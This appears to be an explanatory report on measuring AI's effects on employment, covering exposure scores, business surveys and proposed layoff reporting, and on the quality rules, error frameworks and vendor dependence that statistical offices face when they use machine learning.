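BLS could test the ratings the way a statistical office corrects crop predictions, by drawing a random sample of tasks, having workers do them with and without AI, and comparing the time saved with the ratings. A few hundred timed tasks could show whether the models overrate whole kinds of work, such as writing or calculation, but would not give a reliable score for each occupation.

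Tests of exposure measures give mixed results. The investment firm Apollo (2026) cites a national survey by Bick and colleagues in which these measures explained only about half of the variation in how much workers used generative AI. Workers' own characteristics account for much of the rest, so the scores are useful for comparing broad groups but unreliable for individual workers.

Testing AI exposure scores against the official job projections would be partly circular. Slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show that its staff used the Felten and Eloundou scores to pick occupations that AI was likely to affect when preparing those projections. A finding that highly exposed occupations had weak projections would therefore partly reflect the bureau's choice of occupations.

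Occupations exposed to AI also don't necessarily lose jobs. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that BLS expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7% from 2025 to 2035, compared with almost 4% for all jobs, and data scientist jobs to grow by 35%, partly because of demand for AI. Yet agencies are already planning to use the exposure categories to monitor the labor market. According to *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, California's employment department (EDD) is working to combine its own job figures with such measures.

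### Job losses that companies attribute to AI

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change.

These percentages must refer to AI users rather than to all businesses, because only about 5% of businesses used AI in the first winter, but 5.4% of the answers reported a change in employment. In the second round, 18% of businesses used AI, so 2.0% of users is about 0.4% of all businesses, or one in 280. That is about 420 of the roughly 117,000 businesses that responded, too few to break down by industry and state.

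The survey also counts firms instead of jobs, so a company that cuts 10,000 posts counts the same as one that cuts a single post. A firm that stops hiring graduates but expands elsewhere reports no change, or even an increase. A call center that loses its main client to an AI service may attribute its job cuts to losing the client, not to AI. The survey is therefore good evidence that few businesses knowingly cut staff because of AI up to early 2026, but weak evidence of how many jobs AI had removed.

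Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in many business functions and had invested more in it. After accounting for these factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' own use of AI. This fits the idea that firms cut jobs when they reorganize around AI rather than when employees use a chatbot, but firms under financial pressure might also be more likely both to reorganize around AI and to cut jobs.

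Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

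The main official surveys can't show how AI is affecting employment, because they record job losses without asking whether AI caused them. BLS once interviewed employers about the reasons for large layoffs, but it ended that program in 2013 to save money. Several proposals in Congress would restore something like it. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs, hires, retraining and unfilled positions due to AI.

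The count of unfilled positions would be the most valuable addition, because employers can reduce their staff without dismissing anyone. But it would be the hardest to verify, since a job that nobody advertised leaves no record. The layoff count also depends on the company's judgment. Suppose a bank buys an AI system, merges two offices and loses customers in the same year, then dismisses 1,000 people. Its lawyers could defend attributing 100 or 900 of those layoffs to AI. A company might prefer the higher number to impress investors, or the lower one to avoid public anger or a new tax. To measure the errors, the department would need to audit a random sample of reports using internal plans and interviews with former staff.

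### Is AI displacing entry-level workers?

A regulator could use the Current Population Survey, which records both age and occupation, to study whether AI is reducing the number of young software developers, but the sample is small. Each respondent represents about 3,500 people, so if the country has 140,000 developers aged 22 to 25, about 40 of them are in the survey in a given month. That number would have to fall by more than 40% from the same month a year earlier before chance became an unlikely explanation. Combining 12 months of interviews brings in about 150 different people, and the survey could then detect a fall of roughly a quarter. It would probably still miss a real fall of 10%, which would be a serious change in hiring.

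The measured effect of AI on jobs also depends on occupation codes. If one in ten young developers starts to describe the same work as "AI engineer", and the coding system puts that title under data scientists, the recorded number of young developers falls by 10% even though everyone has kept their job. The ONS made the same kind of error when it miscoded occupations in 2021.

The regulator could avoid both problems by looking at a larger group of exposed occupations, but then the result depends on which occupations are included. This invented example uses two plausible lists:

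| Young workers | Last year | This year | On list A | On list B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 400,000 | 380,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Software developers | 140,000 | 125,000 | Yes | No |
| Medical secretaries | 100,000 | 125,000 | No | Yes |

On list A, employment in exposed occupations falls by 6.5%. On list B, it rises by 1%.

Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations that BLS considered exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The fall is larger without medical secretaries and assistants, a fast-growing group among the 18. The 18 occupations account for about 10 million jobs, so the fall is about 20,000 jobs, and miscoding two jobs in every thousand would be enough to produce it. The annual figures also combine about three years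 of employers' reports, which makes a sudden change look gradual.

Researchers using different scores of AI exposure have reached different conclusions. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help rate tasks, and linked higher exposure to lower employment and shorter hours. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) used five other measures and found little sign of harm. The group argues that consistent results across all five strengthen its findings. They do so only to the extent that the measures have different errors, but several of them rate the same government descriptions of occupations.

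Even a clear fall in young developers' employment would not show whether AI caused it, because employers often stop hiring beginners first in a downturn. The regulator would have to compare young developers with older ones, and with young workers in jobs less exposed to AI, then check whether the gaps are wider than in earlier downturns. Each comparison would split an already small sample into smaller groups.

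### What a legal trigger could rest on

A legal trigger is a figure that brings a duty or payment into effect, so people will have a reason to dispute or influence it. Suppose a law passed in September 2025 had required employers to offer training once 20% of businesses used AI. The measured rate passed 20% in May 2026, after the question was reworded. Under the old wording, it would have been about 13% if it had kept rising at its earlier pace, so the rewording would have imposed the duty years early.

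| Figure | Could support | Could not support |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's national AI-use rate | A broad threshold, if the law fixes the wording and requires a period of overlap before any change | A decision about one state or industry |
| BLS exposure categories | Choosing where to offer training or study jobs more closely | A duty on particular employers, or a finding that AI destroyed jobs |
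| Companies' own counts of AI layoffs | Choosing which companies to investigate | A tax, fine or benefit that depends on the count |
| Jobs by industry in employers' tax reports | A trigger based on a large fall in employment | A conclusion about the cause, or about one occupation |

The national AI-use rate becomes too noisy to rely on when it is split into small parts. In early 2026, the rate for health care and social assistance went from 21.6% to 18.6% and back to 21.8% within four weeks. Consecutive surveys go to different panels, so the swing is more likely due to chance than to a real drop and recovery in AI use. A regulator who must act on one industry should average at least six surveys, enough to cover every panel once.

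Tax reports are the strongest of the four sources because they cover nearly all payroll jobs and employers file them for another purpose. But they usually do not include the worker's occupation. If Congress required employers to add a job title, an office could count young developers directly, without an exposure score and with almost no sampling error. It would still have to code the titles and check a sample by hand. A law could then set in advance which occupations it covers and how large a fall in employment would trigger help for displaced workers, without anyone having to prove that AI was the cause.

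## The rules statistical offices have written for AI

Statistical offices are writing rules for AI while much of their own use of it is still experimental. UK producers of official statistics still use AI mainly in research, testing and administrative support, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026). The regulator bases this on its casework and says that nobody has an overall view of how much AI the statistical system uses.

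International surveys report wider use, partly because they count experiments. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 41 organizations, of which only 5% neither used nor tested AI. Forty-six percent used or tested it for data processing, such as correcting or classifying records. The figures don't separate pilots from production.

A later survey by AIML4OS, a European project on AI in official statistics, found that 26 of 29 institutions used machine learning (*WP4 Survey 1 Results*). But 23 of those 26 said they needed to get better at putting models into production and maintaining them. The three that did not use it gave reasons such as a lack of staff, methods too opaque to audit, and traditional methods that still worked.

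Routine use is most common in coding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used machine learning to code injury reports for more than a decade. At the Census Bureau, a program coded about 30% of industry and occupation answers in 2012, and clerks coded the rest. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) reports that language models now reduce the number of cases clerks code by about 500,000 a year. The UK regulator's finding therefore doesn't apply to every country.

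### Binding rules and advice

Of the 26 institutions in the AIML4OS survey that used machine learning, 10 had rules written for it. Ten of the other 16 were discussing such rules, and three had no plans for any.

Germany has some of the clearest binding rules. *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks* (Dumpert, 2025) explains that German statistical offices must assess machine learning on six dimensions: accuracy, robustness, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. Detailed guidelines are also binding. For example, staff must record why they chose a method and state whether a robustness test concerns single predictions or the published total.

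The German list grew out of international advice. *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains a quality framework for algorithms. Its dimensions, as Choi lists them in a presentation, are the same as the German ones except that robustness is missing. An office choosing between a neural network and a simple formula would compare how often each is right, whether staff can explain the results, whether a rerun gives the same answer, how long each takes to build and run, and what the extra accuracy costs. The framework sets no pass mark, so two offices could apply it to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

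UNECE followed this in 2025 with a framework for responsible AI. The Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, describes it as practical guidance on principles such as fairness, accountability, transparency and validity. The framework is not binding, so its effect depends on the procedures each office builds around such principles. *Navigating Responsible AI* (Sarakinos, 2024) describes Statistics Canada's approach. An internal office reviews AI systems, and its planned tools include scorecards and a registry. Under a draft scheme, ordinary purchased software gets standard IT checks, while a system that produces statistics also gets checks on its data and method. The extra checks are sensible because a bad imputation model, unlike a bad email assistant, changes published figures.

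AIML4OS is writing a single framework for statistical models, machine learning and generative AI. Its members worked on the draft in March 2026. According to AIML4OS's *Newsletter #6*, most of it should be ready by the end of 2026, with examples to follow in the first half of 2027. Grippo (2024) cautions in *AIML4OS WP5 Standards, methodological and implementation frameworks* that no standard will fit every use. The project is coordinating with revisions of the European Code of Practice, but the framework will remain advice unless that code or national rules incorporate it.

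The UK has no separate AI rules for official statistics. The ten standards in the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) don't mention AI, and the regulator applies them to a language model as to any other method. An office that codes answers with a model has to look for bias, measure the model's error where possible, compare the results with other sources and keep reviewing whether the model is suitable. Before a planned change of method, it must warn users, explain the size of the effect and recalculate earlier figures where possible. This is hard to do if a supplier changes the model without telling the office.

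In the United States, the main binding text is OMB's 2024 regulation, but no binding federal rule appears to deal specifically with AI in statistics. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) and the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Ethical AI Principles for Statistical Practitioners* are advisory. At a 2026 meeting on AI in federal statistics, speakers recommended human review, documentation and continued monitoring. Lynda Laughlin of the Census Bureau said agencies need to know where errors concentrate and how they affect published statistics, which is more specific than most of the written principles.

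| Rules | Force | What they ask of a model |
|---|---|---|
| German quality guidelines | Binding | Documented tests on six dimensions |
| UK Code of Practice | Binding, and the regulator can withdraw accreditation | The same as for any other method |
| US regulation of 2024 | Binding, with little enforcement | Transparent, reproducible methods as far as feasible |
| UNECE frameworks of 2022 and 2025 | Advice | Five quality dimensions, and principles such as fairness |
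| AIML4OS framework | Advice, unfinished | Quality, method and implementation |

### Total Machine Learning Error

A rule that demands accuracy is only useful if the office knows where errors can come from. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, adapt the total survey error framework to trained models and call the result Total Machine Learning Error. They start by observing that a model is itself an estimate, based on a sample of training examples whose labels are measurements that can be wrong.

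| Error in a survey | Counterpart in a model |
|---|---|
| Some people have no chance of selection | Some kinds of case never appear among the training examples |
| A different sample would give a different estimate | Different examples would give a different model |
| People give wrong answers | Examples carry wrong labels or faulty inputs |
| None | The formula leaves out something that matters |
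| None | The population changes after training |

To explain the last row, Puts and colleagues borrow an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory owner may ask how many bolts in one box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine tends to make. Statistical offices mostly answer the first kind of question, such as how many people had jobs in March. A model has to learn how the machine works, because the office will use the model on boxes that don't exist yet. Even a perfect count of every past box would not show that the machine will behave the same way next year.

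The framework covers a model's training, testing and application. Developers usually set aside some of their examples for testing, so the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. A good score then shows only that the model works on cases of that kind. Puts and colleagues call this internal validity, and use external validity for success on the population the office wants to describe. When the office applies the model, errors in the new data, such as missing households, add to the model's own errors.

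Statistics Netherlands tried to count online platforms from the text of business websites. Its experts supplied 569 platforms, and it trained a model on these and an equal number of other sites. The model classified 82% of the test cases correctly but greatly overestimated the number of platforms in the country. Only 0.22% of businesses with websites were platforms, compared with half of the examples.

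In later experiments, staff tried several ways to count the platforms. Judging from the figures below, they ran a test on about 30,000 websites, of which 69 were platforms.

| Method | Platforms counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count the sites the model labels as platforms | 2,991 | 90.1% |
| Add up the model's probabilities | 7,657 | 90.1% |
| Correct the probabilities for rarity, then add them up | 637 | 98.5% |
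| Combine up to ten corrected models | 306 | 99.3% |

The correction adjusts for the artificial share of platforms in training. In its simplest form, the formula is

corrected odds = model's odds × true odds of a platform / odds of a platform in training

If the model gives a site a 90% chance of being a platform, the odds are 9 to 1. The odds of a site being a platform were 1 to 1 in the training data but are about 0.0022 to 1 in the population. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 0.0022 = 0.02, a chance of about 2%. The formula needs a rough figure for the true share of platforms, which an office can get from an ordinary survey. Even the best method in the table counts more than four times as many platforms as there are.

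A test score can also stay about the same while a model improves. To find creative businesses in Eindhoven, a team trained a model on 110 known examples and a random sample of other websites. The model scored 86% on its test set, but when people inspected 370 of the sites it rated highly, only 52% were creative businesses. The team added those 370 sites to the training examples. The new model scored 85% on its test set, but 87% of the sites it rated highly were creative businesses.

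The framework works better as a checklist than as a calculation. Puts and colleagues concede that errors from a model's assumptions are almost impossible to quantify, so an office can't add up the rows of the table and publish a total margin of error.

### Five additions to a quality report

Offices already publish quality reports on their sources, methods and limitations. Five additions would let an outsider check a model as well.

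The report should state where the training examples came from, who labeled them, which groups or kinds of case are scarce, and whether the examples include output from an earlier model. Statistics Netherlands labeled a large set of websites with one model and trained another on a random sample of them, and accuracy fell from 93% to 88%. If a company built the model, the statistical office should ask it for this information and publish a list of what remains unknown.

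The report should list the automated steps, the confidence threshold for sending a case to a person, and how staff override the model. A dated record of software changes would let users check whether a jump in a series coincides with one.

**Validation.** The office should compare the model's results with expert decisions or a more complete data source, separately for each important group. This requires new data, because a good model has already used every available fact that helps predict the answer, and those facts cannot serve as an independent check.

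The margin of error should include uncertainty from the model. An office can estimate this by retraining the model many times on resampled examples and measuring how much the result varies. Suppose a rate has a standard error of 0.20 points from sampling, and the results from retraining have a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25 points. If the office uses a large commercial model that it can't retrain, it can vary the prompt or compare several models, but this gives only a rough estimate.

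The office should use version control to keep the exact model, prompts, settings, training data and software behind each figure, so that it can reproduce figures from earlier months.

These records take staff time, and many offices lack the skills to keep them. Offices could begin with the models that directly affect published totals and keep lighter records for the others.

### Scoring a model as the true figures arrive

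A single test before launch gives little evidence of how a model will perform over years of use. An office could score every prediction once the true figure is known. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid called this approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential".

Each period, the office records its prediction and confidence level before it sees the true value. Once that value is known, the office adds the result to a running record and never removes a bad one. Suppose the office publishes a model's 90% intervals every month, and four of the first 12 true values fall outside them. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors were unrelated, four or more misses would happen only about 3% of the time. After that many misses, the office should widen the intervals or look for drift.

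For a coding program, the office can use the Brier score:

score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the code was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a lower score is better.

| Stated probability | Codes that are right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |

The program in the second row has lost accuracy without lowering its confidence. The program in the third row is equally inaccurate but scores better because its confidence matches its accuracy. This matters when the office uses a confidence threshold to decide which cases people should check, since some cases that need checking will be missed if the program is overconfident.

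The method works only if true figures later become available. They come out every December for Canadian crops and once a year for US payrolls, but may take a decade for a poverty map. Coding has no later source to check against, so the office has to keep drawing new gold-standard samples. With 200 cases a month and a program that is right 80% of the time, each month's accuracy estimate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A sudden fall of ten points would usually show up immediately, but a fall of two points would take about a year to detect.

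If an office retrains its model often, it has to score the version that produced each published figure, since a newer version may have been trained on the cases used to judge it. When it replaces a model, it should also run the old and new versions side by side for several periods, because scores alone cannot measure the size of the break in the series.

### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Dumpert, who works at Germany's Federal Statistical Office, argues that German official statistics do not need a separate ethical framework for AI. He identifies six risks: incorrect statistics, profiling of individuals, responsibility passing to an algorithm, leaks of sensitive data, amplified bias and environmental damage. In his view, existing law and quality standards already deal with all but the last.

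His case is strong on responsibility and privacy. Legally, the statistical office is the one acting, whatever software it uses, and European standards make its managers responsible for the methods. A 1983 ruling by Germany's constitutional court bars offices from combining data in ways that allow profiling, whether or not they use AI. An authority's ethical code could not override these laws and might only repeat them.

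The argument is weaker on accuracy. Dumpert points out that existing principles require accurate results and sound methods. But a team could follow them in good faith, test its model on a balanced set of examples and still publish a count of online platforms that is far too high. The team also needs an instruction to test the model on cases drawn from the population.

Dumpert does not really reject such instructions, since he counts Germany's binding guidelines for machine learning among the existing quality standards. In *Quality dimensions of machine learning in official statistics*, Saidani and Dumpert write that offices need guidance tailored to machine learning because they designed and interpreted their quality guidance with "classical" production in mind. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation similarly holds that the Code already covers AI, but it is updating its 2022 guidance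 on models to apply clearly to AI tools. It has also asked the National Statistician's Office to explain, within six months of the next National Statistician taking up the post, how the existing standards apply to AI.

The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to add new principles, and fairness is the best test case. Schenk and Kern (2024) argue that UNECE's framework for algorithms should include fairness as a separate dimension. Dumpert answers that official statistics must describe conditions as they are, and that accurate figures for every relevant group are enough. Suppose a program codes 97% of jobs correctly for nine tenths of workers and 77% for the other tenth, who are mostly recent immigrants. The program is 95% accurate overall, so a rule about overall accuracy would miss the problem. Requiring accuracy tests for each group would reveal it, whether or not anyone called it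 fairness. Specific duties to test and publish therefore matter more than a new list of values.

Dumpert accepts only one gap, environmental impact. In its updated guidance, the UK regulator will ask offices to consider how they manage environmental impacts and whether a model is worth its cost.

### Relying on a model that belongs to a company

Companies build the most capable language models, and an office that uses one usually cannot inspect its training data or keep a copy. Choi and colleagues warn of vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too costly, and of interruptions to production. The supplier could also raise the price or withdraw the version the office tested. A contract might restrict what the office can publish about the model's errors.

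Offices still have reasonable grounds for using such models. An office can measure a model's errors on a gold-standard sample, and use a probability sample to correct totals based on its predictions, without knowing how the model works. Commercial models also give small offices abilities they could not build themselves. Statistical offices have long relied on proprietary software and commercial cloud services.

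But a test shows only how the current version performs. Suppose a company replaces its model in June, and the measured number of care workers rises by 4% in July. If the office can't run the old version on July's answers, it can't separate a change in employment from a change in the model. It could have experts code samples from both months, but detecting a 4% difference in one occupation might take thousands of cases. A minister who disliked the figure could blame the software, and the office would struggle to prove otherwise.

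One solution is an open model, whose developer publishes the learned numbers so that anyone can download and run it. The office can keep the file for as long as it likes. It can also run the model on its own computers, which protects confidentiality because people's answers never have to go to a commercial service that might retain them. UNECE has drafted a charter that recommends open-source software because others can review it and reproduce the results. An open model allows less of this if its developer keeps the training data secret. The office also has to pay for computers and for staff who can run the system reliably. Institutions in the AIML4OS survey needed to improve that skill more often than any other.

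If the office keeps a commercial model, a contract can solve part of the problem. It could require the supplier to keep each version available for a fixed period, give notice of changes and allow the office to publish its tests. For a monthly series that users compare with the year before, the old version should remain available for at least 13 months. The office should also save every answer the model gives, so that it can rebuild past totals after the supplier withdraws the model. But it can't tell from saved answers how the old model would have coded new cases. Public bodies may also have limited room to negotiate, and Choi lists procurement among the difficulties statistical offices face with AI.

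The third approach is for offices to share public infrastructure. AIML4OS (2025) describes work on a shared computing service, the SSP Cloud, with the specialized chips that large models need. The service uses a platform developed by Insee, the French statistical office. The AIML4OS project is also writing guides so that other offices can build their own. *The AI/ML One-Stop-Shop* (ODowd, 2025) presents the project as a way to build and sustain "AI commons" for European statistics. Ireland's Central Statistics Office, which coordinates the project, reports that by its halfway point this spring the project involved 230 people from 16 countries and had completed 10 deliverables, with 29 still to come.

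Shared infrastructure lowers costs for small offices, which could use open models without each buying the same equipment. However, the project offers its platform for experiments, and an office that publishes unemployment figures on a fixed date needs guaranteed capacity and technical support. A mistake in a shared model could also affect statistics in many countries, so each office would still need to test the models on its own data. The project's funding period ends in 2028. Frankie Kay, its management sponsor, says the partners still have to work with Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to maintain its results after that.
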